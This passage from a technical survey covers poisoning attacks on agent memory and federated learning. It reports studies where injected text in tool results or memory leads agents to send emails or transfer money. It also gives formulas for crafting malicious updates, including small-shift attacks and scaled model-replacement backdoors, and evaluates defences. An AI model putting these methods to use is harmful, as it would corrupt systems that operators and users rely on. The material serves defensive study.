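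The re-test was small, with one pair of patients, one target question and only two to four attack questions at a time. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues argue that a real hospital system, with millions of records, would be very hard to attack. But the total matters less than the number of records about the same patient, and a newly admitted patient may have no legitimate records in the memory. Similarly, the size of the document collection gave almost no protection against PoisonedRAG.

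### Stored, retrieved and acted on

In the re-test, the Llama agent accepted nearly every false record but never used the wrong patient number. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) examines this gap between storing and acting by tracing one malicious text through five memory systems. Its benchmark has 155 sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, each 3 to 60 sessions long. The researchers add the text to a single tool result, normally in the first session. The agent then continues its ordinary tasks, and each memory system processes the sessions in its own way. The attacker's goals are harmless stand-ins, such as sending a specified email or transferring $10.

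The table gives GPT-5.6-Luna's results for the 93 sequences that stay within one type of work. The text counts as stored if the memory holds it in full, its meaning or a fragment of it after the first session.

| Memory system | Stored (share of runs) | Retrieved (share of later sessions) | Action after retrieval | Action (share of all later tasks) | At least one later action (share of runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
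| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 23% | 21% | 46% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 24% | 20% | 39% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 24% | 15% | 17% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 14% | 8% | 15% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 23% | 8% | 25% |

Storage rates are high because malicious text can be stored even if the agent does not obey it. A-MEM, for instance, files a note on every completed session, and the malicious text is part of that session. Mem0 uses a language model to extract facts, which may be why it dropped the text more often.

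Much can then be lost between storage and retrieval. Graphiti stores a full account of each session but returns only short facts about how things are related. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the stored account contained the text word for word, but the retrieved facts omitted it.

Even when the memory returned the text, the agent acted on it at most about a quarter of the time. For A-MEM, multiplying the retrieval rate by this rate gives 0.90 × 0.23 ≈ 0.21 across all later tasks. The agent had obeyed in only 21% to 25% of runs when it first read the text, so much of the loss comes from the model not following the instruction rather than from the memory losing it. In sequences that mixed all four types of work, the agent was also less likely to act on a retrieved instruction during tasks of another type.

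An attacker who refines the text does better. Yang and colleagues had a second model revise it over several rounds, using a description of the memory system and feedback from a separate practice environment. The share of runs with at least one later action rose in all five systems, to between 30% (Graphiti) and 71% (A-MEM). For Letta, action after retrieval rose from 24% to 64%. In three of the five systems, the revised text worked less often than the original in the session where the agent first read it, so an operator watching only that session would have seen less of the attack.

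The text could also spread, because an agent that acts on it may record the action as a new memory, which then looks like a precedent. Depending on the system, 37% to 63% of the sessions that retrieved the revised text drew on at least one such memory. Deleting the original entry would not have removed these memories.

The last 31 sequences tested a memory that was already in use. Before the first task, the memory system took in about 48 sessions of ordinary conversation, or roughly 500 messages. The agent then acted on the poisoned text in at most 5.3% of later tasks (with Memora) and never with Letta. All five systems had lower rates than on the same task sequences without the history. For A-MEM and Memora, retrieval of the text dropped by over 30% because ordinary memories took its place in the search results. When the agent did retrieve the text, it acted on it about as often as before.

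Harm can be frequent even when the rate per task is low, because an attacker who wants a single payment needs only one action in a run. With the history in place, 45% of Memora's runs and 31% of A-MEM's included at least one later action.

MemoryDojo follows one agent across its own sessions, so we can only infer how its results apply to many agents that share a memory. A second agent reading the same store is much like the first agent in a later session, so storage and retrieval should work similarly. Whether the second agent would act on a poisoned entry is harder to predict. Agents with different jobs would probably obey less often, as in the mixed sequences, but each agent that did obey could add new copies of the entry. A busy shared store would also collect honest records faster, which should dilute the attack unless few of those records concern the attack's subject.

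### Inspecting and scoring entries

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) observes that most work on defences addresses attacks like AgentPoison and MINJA. An obvious first step is to reuse detectors built for prompt injection. Dash and colleagues tested four. The best, PromptArmor, caught 68% of malicious texts and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. It caught 84% of attacks with recognisable signs, such as explicit commands, but only 43% of those that merely looked like facts or past experience. Adapting it to memory attacks did not help.

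Dong and colleagues got similar results using GPT-4o as a detector. When they told it exactly which trick to look for, it caught 131 of 135 attack questions on MIMIC-III but none of the 135 in the shopping test. With a general instruction to flag anything risky, it caught 53 of the shopping attacks but also flagged 34 of 50 legitimate questions on MIMIC-III. According to Yang and colleagues, *MemPoison* showed that filters applied when records are written to memory admit some that become harmful only in combination or after a later trigger.

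A *trust score* rates each entry on a scale rather than passing or failing it, and the agent can check the score again at retrieval. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues computed one from several signals, including whether the agent's code was safe, was relevant to the question and matched known patterns of poisoning. Scores fell as entries aged. The same model served as both agent and guard. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidate entries, which left the memory empty. With Gemini-2.0-Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 entries, each with a perfect score of 1.0, and 54 of those were malicious. The score reflected the model's confidence, which was high even for false entries if they were well phrased.

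These scores rate entries rather than writers. A score for each writer could use evidence outside the text, such as how often colleagues had corrected that person's earlier entries. But an attacker could hijack a trusted account or behave well until their score was high. Deshmukh and Das use related evidence in *MemShield*. They argue that metadata reveals poisoning coordinated across a few accounts, and that defences that read only the content miss it.

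*SMSR*, the paper on defending agent memory, goes further and claims to prove that no fixed filter that judges entries by content alone can guarantee safety. It argues that an attacker can always write fluent false text close enough to the question to pass. This argument applies to filters based on relevance or style, but it doesn't rule out a filter that compares claims with a trusted record. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues suggest such a check against MINJA, where the system would confirm any redirected patient number in a database that the agent can't alter.

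### Tracing where an entry came from

A defence that checks where an entry came from does not have to judge its text. In the first part of *SMSR*, a server signs every entry that arrives through the official write path with a secret key, and the agent ignores entries without a valid signature. In tests on 15 questions about company policy, attackers who wrote directly to the database succeeded 93% to 100% of the time without the defence and never with it. The agent answered 90% of ordinary questions correctly both with and without the defence. The main practical drawback is that changing the key invalidates all older memories.

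Signatures would stop an attacker who writes directly into the store, as in *AgentPoison*, but they don't stop MINJA, because the agent itself writes the false record and the server signs it like any other. The success rate stayed at 93% to 100% when the attacker was a legitimate user.

*MemLineage* (2026) signs a trust label for every entry and records which sources each agent-written memory derives from. The sources matter because an agent's summary of a malicious page is the agent's own writing, and its wording does not distinguish it from a summary of an honest page. If the sources are recorded, an operator could treat the summary with the same suspicion as the page, and could find derived entries like those that spread in MemoryDojo.

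Lin and colleagues describe two systems that apply this idea to memories that pass between agents or are used in skills. MAPLE-Guard rechecks an entry when it moves from one agent's private memory to a shared one. Zep Agent Skills links each part of a skill to the runs that support it and withdraws the skill from search if someone deletes one of those runs.

Provenance depends on identifying the source correctly. Microsoft's "Summarize with AI" buttons make this difficult because the hidden instruction reaches the assistant as part of the user's own request. The system would name the user as the source unless it also recorded the link that supplied the prompt.

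### Comparing memories with one another

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, start from the observation that a false memory may look reasonable alone and lead to an odd conclusion in use. Their example is a rule to prioritise urgent-looking emails, which is sensible until a phishing email arrives. For each query, the defence retrieves K related memories and has the model reason from each one separately. It reduces each line of reasoning to a path ρ_i, a chain of things and the relations between them, and scores how far that path diverges from the set P of all K paths. It keeps memory m_i only if

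S_div(ρ_i, P) ≤ τ,

where S_div is the divergence score and τ is a threshold. The rejected paths go into a second store of "lessons", which the agent checks before it acts, so that it doesn't repeat the mistake.

Wei and colleagues report that A-MemGuard cut attack success rates by over 95%, and by over 97% in tests on a hospital agent. The reduction was smaller, at over 60%, for indirect attacks, in which the agent itself stores the false record and then builds on it. A-MemGuard also had the highest accuracy on harmless tasks of all the defences they compared. It requires extra computation because the model must reason separately from every retrieved memory.

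The method assumes that most records in memory are genuine, but it compares only the K retrieved records with one another. Fifteen false records about one patient make up 1.5% of a store of 1,000, but if three of them are among four records retrieved, the genuine record becomes the outlier. The defence would then discard it and could file the correct reasoning as a mistake to avoid. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports an attack, FARMA, that exploits this weakness by flooding the store with consistent forged entries until they form the consensus.

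The comparison also needs more than one record. *MemForm* (2026), which adapts A-MemGuard for a benchmark, therefore skips the consensus check when the agent has only one. A shared memory would often have only one record on a new subject.

### A guarantee against a few false entries

The second part of *SMSR* deals with attackers who are legitimate users, so their entries carry valid signatures. For each question, the software retrieves a pool of m candidate entries, draws k of them at random and has the model answer from those. It repeats the draw n times. A language model acting as judge labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the system returns an answer with the most common label.

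The guarantee follows from counting. If t of the m candidates are false, a single draw contains none of them with probability

p_clean = C(m − t, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With m = 20, k = 5 and t = 1, this is 0.75, so each draw has a one in four chance of including the false entry. In the worst case, every such draw produces the false answer. For that answer to win a majority of five draws, at least three must include the entry, which happens with probability 10.4%. In 450 trials, the measured success rate was 8.0%.

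The bound weakens quickly as false entries accumulate, from 40% for two to 68% for three. It also depends on having enough honest entries to fill the pool. With only ten honest entries and one false one, the bound was 41.5% and the measured rate 37.8%. If all 15 of a MINJA attacker's records reached a pool of 20, the guarantee would be worthless because only one draw in 15,504 would be free of them.

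The proof for the vote assumes that a false answer needs three of the five votes, but the published procedure returns the most common of three labels: correct, malicious or neither. Two votes for correct, two for malicious and one for neither would be a tie, so the guarantee also depends on how the software breaks ties. In the experiments, each question came with a specified correct answer and a specified malicious one. An operator would have neither and would have to rely on the judge to recognise malicious answers without them.

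Each question requires five answers and five judgements instead of one answer, and the share of ordinary questions answered correctly fell from 90% to 85%. The guarantee did not bring better results in practice. Under the same conditions, a simplified version of A-MemGuard, which compared the model's answers with and without memory, held the attack's success rate to 3.8%. *SMSR* treats the two methods as comparable and argues that its own has the advantage of a known worst case.

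That worst case holds only if something limits the number of false entries. An operator could cap how many entries one account may add on one subject. Dong and colleagues expect attackers to get round such limits by working together from several accounts.

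## Poisoned updates to a jointly trained model

An operator who suspects an entry in a document collection or an agent's memory can read it and delete it. In federated learning, however, the shared knowledge base is a list of model parameters, often millions, and no single parameter is true or false. The server never receives the data behind a client's update, so it can only compare the update with other updates or with a trusted reference.

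### Federated averaging

Training runs in rounds. In round t, the server sends the global model θ^t to N clients. Client i trains it further on its own data and returns the result, θ_i^t. The server then computes the next global model as

θ^(t+1) = Σ_i ρ_i θ_i^t,

where the weights ρ_i add up to 1. McMahan and colleagues introduced this method, federated averaging, in 2017. A client's weight is normally its share of all the training examples. Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, write the aim of training with weights of the same kind: the server looks for the parameters that minimise the weighted sum of the clients' losses, where a client's loss measures how badly the model does on that client's data.

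If updates are weighted by how much data each client reports, a malicious client can gain influence by claiming more examples than it has. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore weights all the updates it accepts equally.

Each parameter of the global model contributes to its answers on many inputs and for every client, so a change made by one client affects all the other clients. Which client changed which parameter cannot be determined from the averaged model. Even if the server has kept the individual updates, subtracting a bad one later does not undo the damage, because honest clients have since trained from the model it changed.

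### Poisoned data and altered updates

An attacker who controls a client can poison its training data, for instance by relabelling pictures of a 3 as an 8, and let the ordinary software compute the update. The attacker can instead alter the update itself and send any numbers. Poisoning the data takes less access, since the owner of a phone could do it by typing nonsense, whereas altering the update means tampering with the software.

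Altering the update directly is more powerful than poisoning the training data, because an attacker who can send any update can also send the one that poisoned data would have produced. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) tested both approaches in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*. Two kinds of data poisoning, including simple label flipping, had limited success against aggregation rules designed to resist attack, while altered updates did a lot of damage.

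An untargeted attack aims to lower the model's overall accuracy. An attacker with the same access can also plant a backdoor, which can leave accuracy on ordinary inputs almost intact.

### Mean, median, trimmed mean and Krum

In a simple example, five clients with equal weights propose changes to a single parameter. One client is an attacker, and the four honest clients propose changes of 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, an average of 1.05.

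If the server takes the mean, the attacker can choose the outcome. To make the mean equal T, the attacker sends 5T − 4.2, where 4.2 is the sum of the honest values. Sending −4.2 cancels the honest clients' updates, and sending −10 moves the mean to −1.16. The attacker doesn't know the honest sum but can estimate it by training honestly first. One of the attacks in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach.

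*Byzantine-robust* aggregation rules are designed to limit what c malicious clients can do. Two of these rules treat each parameter separately. The *coordinate-wise median* takes the middle value, or the average of the middle two if the number of clients is even. The *trimmed mean* drops the β largest and β smallest values, with β at least c, and averages the rest.

*Krum* compares whole updates. Writing u_i for the update from client i, the server computes

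score(i) = Σ ‖u_i − u_j‖²,

where the sum runs over the N − c − 2 updates closest to u_i. The server adopts the update with the lowest score and discards all the others. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. Krum comes with a convergence guarantee, for certain kinds of training problem, when c < (N − 2)/2.

The table shows each rule's result when the attacker sends an extreme value and when the attacker copies the lowest honest value. The trimmed mean drops one value at each end. Krum is set for one attacker, so it uses the two nearest neighbours.

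| Rule | Attacker sends −10 | Attacker sends 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.16 | 1.0 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Krum | 1.0 or 1.1 (tie) | 0.8 |

Sending −10 moves the median and the trimmed mean no further than sending 0.8 does, so an attacker facing either rule can send a value that looks honest without weakening the attack. In this example, an honest client also sends 0.8, so no test of the numbers could tell the two values apart.

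Krum does worst in the second column. The attacker's 0.8 equals the honest 0.8, so both score 0.04, while the clients at 1.0 and 1.1 score 0.05. Krum therefore adopts 0.8, which is 0.25 below the honest average. The plain mean, which has no defence, moves by only 0.05.

### Small shifts in every parameter

A shift of 0.05 in one parameter hardly matters, but an attacker can shift every parameter and do it again in each round. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, based an attack on this. They assumed that all clients draw their data at random from one source, so that the honest values for parameter j follow a normal distribution with some mean μ_j and standard deviation σ_j. Every corrupted client then sends

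μ_j + z σ_j

for each parameter j, with the same z throughout. The attacker estimates μ_j and σ_j from honest training on the corrupted clients' own data and doesn't need to see anybody else's updates. In the five-client example, 0.8 corresponds to a z of about −1.4.

The largest safe z depends on the numbers of honest and corrupted clients. To control the median, the attacker needs a majority of values at or beyond the chosen one. The c corrupted clients supply most of these, and the rest must be honest clients whose values happen to lie even further out. The number of honest clients needed is

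s = ⌊N/2 + 1⌋ − c.

With 50 clients, 24 of them corrupted, s is 26 − 24 = 2. Baruch and colleagues take the largest z for which Φ(z) < (N − s)/N, where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z. Here (50 − 2)/50 = 0.96, which gives z = 1.75.

This slightly overestimates what the attacker can do. Only 26 of the 50 clients are honest, and 4% of 26 is about one client, not two. Counting only the honest clients gives 24/26 ≈ 0.92 and a z of about 1.43.

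The same shift also gets past Krum, because the malicious update can be closer to the honest updates than they are to one another. Suppose the honest updates vary independently, with standard deviation σ in each of d parameters. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about 2dσ². The attacker's update has no random variation, so its squared distance from an honest one is about (1 + z²)dσ², which is smaller if z is below 1. The corrupted clients can also send identical copies, at distance zero from each other, which lowers their scores further.

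Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on small image classifiers trained by 51 clients. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, their network reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. With 20% of clients corrupted and z = 1, the network lost 28% of that accuracy under plain averaging (falling to about 43%), 45% under the trimmed mean, 52% under Bulyan and 66% under Krum (falling to about 20%). Bulyan runs Krum repeatedly and then applies a trimmed mean to the updates it selects. Under Krum, the network lost a third of its accuracy even with 5% of clients corrupted.

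Plain averaging did best because it dilutes the shift. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 24% of the clients sent values shifted by 1.5 standard deviations, which moved the average by only 1.5 × 0.24 = 0.36 standard deviations. Plain averaging is still a poor choice, because a single client can ruin the average by sending an extreme value.

These experiments used larger shifts than the derivation allows. With 12 corrupted clients out of 51, s is 14 and the formula gives a z of about 0.6, but the MNIST test used 1.5. The CIFAR-10 test used 1 where the formula gives about 0.5. The measured losses therefore don't show that a shift small enough to capture the median would do as much harm.

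### Attacks optimised against a known rule

The attack in *A Little Is Enough* uses the same updates whatever the server's rule. Fang and colleagues instead treated each round as an optimisation problem for a particular rule. Let w be the global model that the server would compute without an attack, and w′ the one it computes with the attack. For each parameter j, let s_j be +1 if honest training would raise the parameter this round and −1 if it would lower it. The attacker chooses the corrupted clients' updates to maximise

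Σ_j s_j (w_j − w′_j),

which pushes the model as far as possible against the direction in which it would have learned. The intuition is that small deviations add up over many rounds.

The attacker controls fewer than half of the clients. With full knowledge, the attacker also sees every honest client's data and model, which is unrealistic but gives an upper bound on the threat. With partial knowledge, the attacker sees only what is on the corrupted clients. An attacker who doesn't know the server's rule can optimise against a likely one, and Fang and colleagues found that the resulting updates often worked against other rules, to varying degrees.

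They attacked models trained on four small datasets of digits, clothing and medical data. For a neural network trained on MNIST with Krum, the attack raised the error rate from 0.11 to 0.75. The result mattered at the time because Krum, the trimmed mean and the median all came with proofs of robustness. The proofs still held under the attack, but they describe only how the error shrinks as data accumulate. They leave out constant factors, so they don't distinguish between one bound and another a hundred times larger.

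### What the theory guarantees

For the trimmed mean, with N clients, c of them corrupted, and n training examples per client, the proven error is of the order

c/(N√n) + 1/√(Nn),

ignoring constants and logarithms. The first term is the attacker's contribution. It shrinks as n grows, because honest clients with more data agree more closely and leave less room for a false value to hide. The proof requires a training problem with a single bowl-shaped minimum, which neural networks don't have, and clients whose data come from the same source.

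A more general bound measures the error in a single round against the spread of the honest updates. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, write it as

‖f(X) − mean(S)‖ ≤ β √‖Σ_S‖,

where X is the set of all updates, S the honest ones, f the aggregation rule and ‖Σ_S‖ the variance of the honest updates in the direction in which they vary most. (The β here is a multiplier, not the number of values that a trimmed mean drops.) For the median and the trimmed mean, the best general guarantee has β growing with √d, the square root of the number of parameters. Lee and colleagues put d above 2^30 for modern networks, so √d exceeds 32,000.

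The small-shift attack shows where √d comes from. A rule that checks each parameter separately may tolerate a shift of half a standard deviation in each. Over a million parameters, these shifts combine into a vector 0.5 × √1,000,000 = 500 standard deviations long, which is far outside the range of honest updates.

An aggregator can use this by looking for the direction in which the updates vary most. If a group of clients' updates have moved a long way together, that direction will point towards them. The server removes the updates that lie furthest out along it and repeats the process. This keeps β roughly constant however many parameters there are, but earlier versions were too slow for large models and required the variance of the honest updates in advance. Lee and colleagues' version, RandEigen, doesn't require that variance, and its running time is roughly proportional to the size of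 the updates. It countered all ten attacks they tried and reduced accuracy by at most 2% when there was no attack. The proof applies when attackers control fewer than one in twelve clients, though the method still worked in experiments where they controlled 20%. Lee and colleagues add that an attack might do harm without biasing any single step by much, and their guarantee would not prevent it.

### Clients whose data differ

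All these bounds weaken as honest clients differ more, and in federated learning they often differ a lot. A children's hospital and a cardiac clinic will send different updates from the same model, even if both follow the protocol. The published abstract of *A Little Is Enough* names high variance between clients as the condition an attacker can exploit.

More data per client does not solve the problem. Suppose eight of ten clients propose to change a parameter by +1 and two propose −1. The correct average is 0.6 if all ten are honest and the two serve different patients, but 1 if the two are attackers. The server receives the same ten numbers either way, so any rule must give the same result, which will be wrong by at least 0.2 in one of the cases. In general, if a share δ of the clients differs from the rest by a gap g, no rule that uses only the updates can guarantee an error below δg/2.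 Collecting more examples per client shrinks g when the data come from a single source, but not when the clients serve different populations.

A strict rule may therefore discard the clients whose data the others lack. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy under several rules on CIFAR-10 with no attackers present. Plain averaging reached 82.0%, the trimmed mean 81.2%, Krum 73.5% and the median 62.1%.

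McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani (2025), in *Stealth by Conformity*, point out that common robust rules accept a wider range of updates in the directions where honest clients naturally vary, which leaves room for attackers. Their attacker tried to plant a backdoor, testing each new global model to see whether the last malicious update had got through and using the result to adjust the next one. This raised the attack's success by an average of 47% against nine robust rules.

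Noise that clients add to protect their privacy also widens the spread of their updates. Wang and colleagues attacked systems that require such noise and found that malicious clients who adapted to Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean could still degrade the model significantly. The damage is harder to repair in these systems because every round uses up some of a client's limited privacy allowance, and the server cannot simply have a client train again once its allowance is gone. *Secure aggregation*, which hides individual updates from the server, is a more basic problem for rules such as Krum, which need to compare those updates.

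### How many clients an attacker can control

Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan report in *XFED* (2026) that earlier attacks typically needed about 20% of the clients. In a system with a million phones, that means 200,000 compromised phones, which must also communicate to agree on their updates. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr, Kairouz and Ramage argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022) that attackers of deployed systems would control a far smaller share than researchers usually tested, and that coordinating so many devices would be costly and risk detection. They considered plain federated averaging enough to protect real systems.

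The risk depends heavily on the size of the federation. Mouri and colleagues simulated 50,000 clients, of which 500 took part in each round. If 0.1% of those clients were malicious, about 60% of rounds would include no attacker, and most of the rest would include only one among the 500 participants. In a federation of ten hospitals that all take part in every round, a single compromised hospital makes up 10% of the participants. Hospitals are harder to break into than phones, but one dishonest employee might be enough to compromise one.

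One reply to Shejwalkar and colleagues is that an attacker can create clients instead of capturing them. The attacks MPAF (2022) and PoisonedFL (2025) use fake clients that run on emulators or virtual machines. An attacker can therefore obtain a large share of the clients cheaply if the system doesn't verify that each one is a real device.

Mouri and colleagues take a different approach and remove the need for coordination. They imagine malware that spreads through a malicious app or a compromised software update and then acts alone on each phone. The malware computes an honest update u and sends

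u + μψ, with ψ = −u/‖u‖,

which adds a step of length μ in the direction opposite to u. To choose μ, the malware looks at how much the global model has changed from round to round. It takes the median change in each parameter, adds four times the typical deviation from that median, and uses the length of the resulting vector. The idea is that the changes the server has accepted in the past indicate how large a deviation it will accept now. The malware needs no knowledge of the server's rule or of other clients' updates.

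The table shows results on MNIST with 20% of clients malicious or fake. Each figure is the loss of accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the last tenth of training. FLAME is a newer defence that clusters similar updates to find anomalies.

| Rule or defence | Accuracy without attack | XFED | *A Little Is Enough* | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 95.0% | 81.4 | 5.0 | 84.9 | 83.6 |
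| Median | 94.6% | 12.2 | 8.0 | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 94.7% | 15.2 | 6.9 | 5.6 | 14.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 94.6% | 12.5 | 7.7 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| FLAME | 93.3% | 79.2 | 11.3 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

Mouri and colleagues conclude that XFED breaks nearly all current defences. On MNIST, it broke FLAME and several other recent methods, which lost about 80 points. But three older, simpler methods (the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum) lost only 12 to 15. They did worse on CIFAR-10, where the median lost 26 points and the trimmed mean lost 51.

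Plain averaging collapsed under XFED and both fake-client attacks, so it is clearly not enough if an attacker can control 20% of clients. Whether an attacker can do so is disputed, and XFED addresses only part of that question. Malware that needs no coordination makes a large share easier to use, but the attacker still has to infect that many devices. Mouri and colleagues also varied the share on MNIST from 1% to 30% and report that 5% was enough to break FLAME and four other defences. Most earlier attacks needed a larger share, but 5% of a million phones is still 50,000.

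They also found that the attack reduced accuracy by fewer points as the clients' data became more different from one another. The model's accuracy without an attack had fallen too, leaving less accuracy to lose, so the smaller drop doesn't mean that such systems are safer.

### Trusted data and trusted clients

A server that has a trusted reference can compare each update with it instead of relying on the majority. Fang and colleagues tried an early version of this in 2019, in which the server tested updates on its own validation data and removed those associated with a large loss. This worked well against updates optimised to attack the trimmed mean, but not against those optimised to attack Krum.

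FLTrust, which Cao, Fang and colleagues published in 2021, checks the direction of each client's update. The server collects a small, trusted *root dataset* and trains the current global model on it to get a reference update g_0. It then computes the cosine similarity between g_0 and each client's update, a measure that retrieval systems also use to compare texts. Updates that point away from g_0 are suspect, however many clients send them. This makes it easy to recognise an update that reverses honest learning, as XFED's can.

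FLTrust was the most consistent defence in Mouri and colleagues' tests. With 20% of clients malicious, XFED lowered the accuracy of the model FLTrust was protecting by 7 points on MNIST and 9 on CIFAR-10. FLTrust also remained effective with 30% malicious. They recommend it wherever a server can collect a root dataset. Where a server can't, they recommend Multi-Krum if fewer than 20% of clients are likely to be malicious.

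FLTrust depends heavily on the contents of its root dataset. When Mouri and colleagues made the classes in the root data less balanced, its accuracy on records of customers' purchases fell from 73.9% to 61.9%. A server operator who can't see the clients' data may not know what a balanced sample would look like. Anyone who could poison the root dataset would also control the standard used to judge every client.

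Zhang and colleagues got much worse results for FLTrust than Mouri and colleagues did. In Zhang's study, the attack from *A Little Is Enough* reduced FLTrust's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 80.6% to 56.5% with 10% of clients malicious. In Mouri's, the same attack with 20% malicious clients lowered its accuracy by about 9 percentage points. The two groups used different networks and numbers of clients, and perhaps different root data, so neither result shows how well FLTrust works in general.

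The results for older rules also depend on the set-up. When Baruch and colleagues tested their attack on CIFAR-10, plain averaging performed best and Krum worst. When Zhang and colleagues ran their version of the attack, with a larger network and 10% of clients malicious, Krum kept 73.3% accuracy and plain averaging only 37.1%. An operator therefore can't choose a rule from a published ranking without testing it on a similar model and data.

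Zhang and colleagues' own method, EnCAgg, replaces trusted data with trusted clients. The server must know at least two clients that are certain to be honest, which might be machines that the operator runs itself. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It projects all the updates onto the two directions in which they vary most, so that each becomes a point on a plane.
2. It groups nearby points into clusters, using the distance between two trusted clients to decide what counts as near.
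3. It finds the cluster that contains those trusted clients, or the one closest to them, and discards the other clusters. It keeps isolated points for now, because an honest client with unusual data may be among them.
4. A small neural network generates artificial points around the edge of the honest cluster, and the server runs the clustering again. Honest outliers can now join the cluster through these points. The server discards everything that is still outside, along with the artificial points, and averages the remaining updates.

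EnCAgg doesn't assume that most clients are honest. With 60% of clients malicious, it kept between 80.4% and 81.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under three attacks, almost matching its accuracy without an attack. Nearly every other method fell below 21%. FLTrust kept 79.4% against one of the attacks and about 20% against the other two. The malicious clients in these tests could alternate between honest and malicious updates, which defeats defences that build up trust over time.

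The CIFAR-10 tests involved only 20 clients, so 10% malicious means two attackers. Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how EnCAgg works, and who keeps the malicious update close to the honest ones on the plane while putting the harmful part into the many directions the projection leaves out. EnCAgg still reached 94.7% accuracy with 60% of clients malicious, compared with 70% to 76% for the other methods. However, the attack was not very strong, since even plain averaging reached 95.5% with 10% of clients malicious.

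Zhang and colleagues prove that training under EnCAgg converges, but if some malicious updates get through, the proof requires the honest updates to be large relative to the spread among all updates. That condition becomes harder to meet as training goes on, because near the best model the honest updates largely cancel out while the differences between clients' data remain. Those differences can still hide malicious updates.

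## Hidden triggers planted in a jointly trained model

When an attack lowers a shared model's accuracy, the operator can see from a test that something is wrong. A backdoor is harder to notice because it causes errors only on inputs that contain the attacker's trigger. The trigger can be an added mark, such as a pattern of pixels, or a natural feature, such as a car of a certain colour. With a natural trigger, the attacker doesn't have to alter any input after training.

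### Replacing the average with one update

The simplest way to plant a backdoor is to train on examples that pair the trigger with the attacker's chosen answer, then submit the result as an ordinary update. This works poorly if the server averages that update with many honest ones. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) got round this by scaling up the malicious update before sending it, a method they called *model replacement*.

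In their version of federated averaging, the server picks m of its n clients for each round and computes

G^(t+1) = G^t + (η/n) Σ_i (L_i − G^t),

where G^t is the current global model, L_i is the model that client i returns, and η is a step size set by the server. The attacker has trained a backdoored model X and wants G^(t+1) to equal X. Solving for the attacker's submission gives

L̃ = G^t + (n/η)(X − G^t) − Σ_honest (L_i − G^t).

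The attacker can't see the last sum. But as training nears its end, the honest clients' changes point in different directions and nearly cancel, so the attacker can leave that sum out and send

L̃ ≈ G^t + γ(X − G^t), with γ = n/η.

Suppose 100 equally weighted clients all take part in a round, so that η = 1 and γ = 100. One parameter is 2.0 and the attacker wants it to be 2.5, so the attacker sends a change of 100 × 0.5 = 50. If the other 99 changes add up to 0.3, the new value is 2.0 + 50.3/100 = 2.503, close to the target. Without the scaling, it would be 2.008. Early in training, the honest clients might each send a change of 0.2. These changes would add up to 19.8, and the scaled attack would overshoot to 2.698.

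Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack on two tasks, with γ = 100 in both. The first was classifying CIFAR-10 photographs, with 10 of 100 clients taking part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars, such as green ones, as birds. The second was predicting the next word in posts by 83,293 Reddit users, with 100 users taking part in each round. Here the attacker wanted the model to predict a chosen word after a trigger phrase, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is".

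A single malicious client, selected for a single round, immediately raised the backdoor's success rate (the share of trigger inputs that produce the attacker's answer) to almost 100%. Poisoned data without scaling failed under the same conditions. For the photographs, the trigger inputs were 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three pictures, so the rate might be lower for other green cars.

The backdoor faded gradually over the next 95 rounds. One of the weaker word backdoors still worked more than 20 rounds later. Backdoors planted near convergence lasted much longer than early ones, which large honest updates soon overwrote.

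An attacker who controls several clients can renew the backdoor whenever the server selects one of them. On CIFAR-10, model replacement with 1% of the clients did as well as data poisoning with 20%, averaged over 100 rounds. In word prediction, model replacement reached an average success rate of 50% with 0.01% of the clients (about eight). Data poisoning needed far more clients. The paper's introduction gives 400, but its results give 2.5%, or about 2,000.

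*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*, a 2026 paper, calls model replacement highly effective but less realistic, because the attacker has to act late in training and know roughly how the server weights updates. However, Bagdasaryan and colleagues say that an attacker can find the scaling factor γ by raising it each round and checking whether the backdoor works. They also found that values well below n/η still gave a high success rate.

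### Why test accuracy stays the same

The attacker trains model X on the backdoor task and the ordinary task at the same time. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, each batch of 64 pictures included 20 with the backdoor and 44 ordinary ones with correct labels, so the model kept its ability to classify ordinary pictures.

An ordinary test also contains very few triggers. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found 30 green cars in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures. If green cars are about as common in the test set, misclassifying all of them would lower accuracy by 0.06 percentage points. Even planting ten backdoors in the word predictor at once lowered its accuracy by less than 1%. To find a backdoor by testing, the operator would have to try the trigger, which only the attacker knows.

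### Rare inputs and rarely updated parameters

Backdoors fade because honest clients keep training. Some of these clients may have correctly labelled inputs that resemble the trigger, and training on them corrects the error directly. Their updates can also happen to change the parameters that the backdoor depends on.

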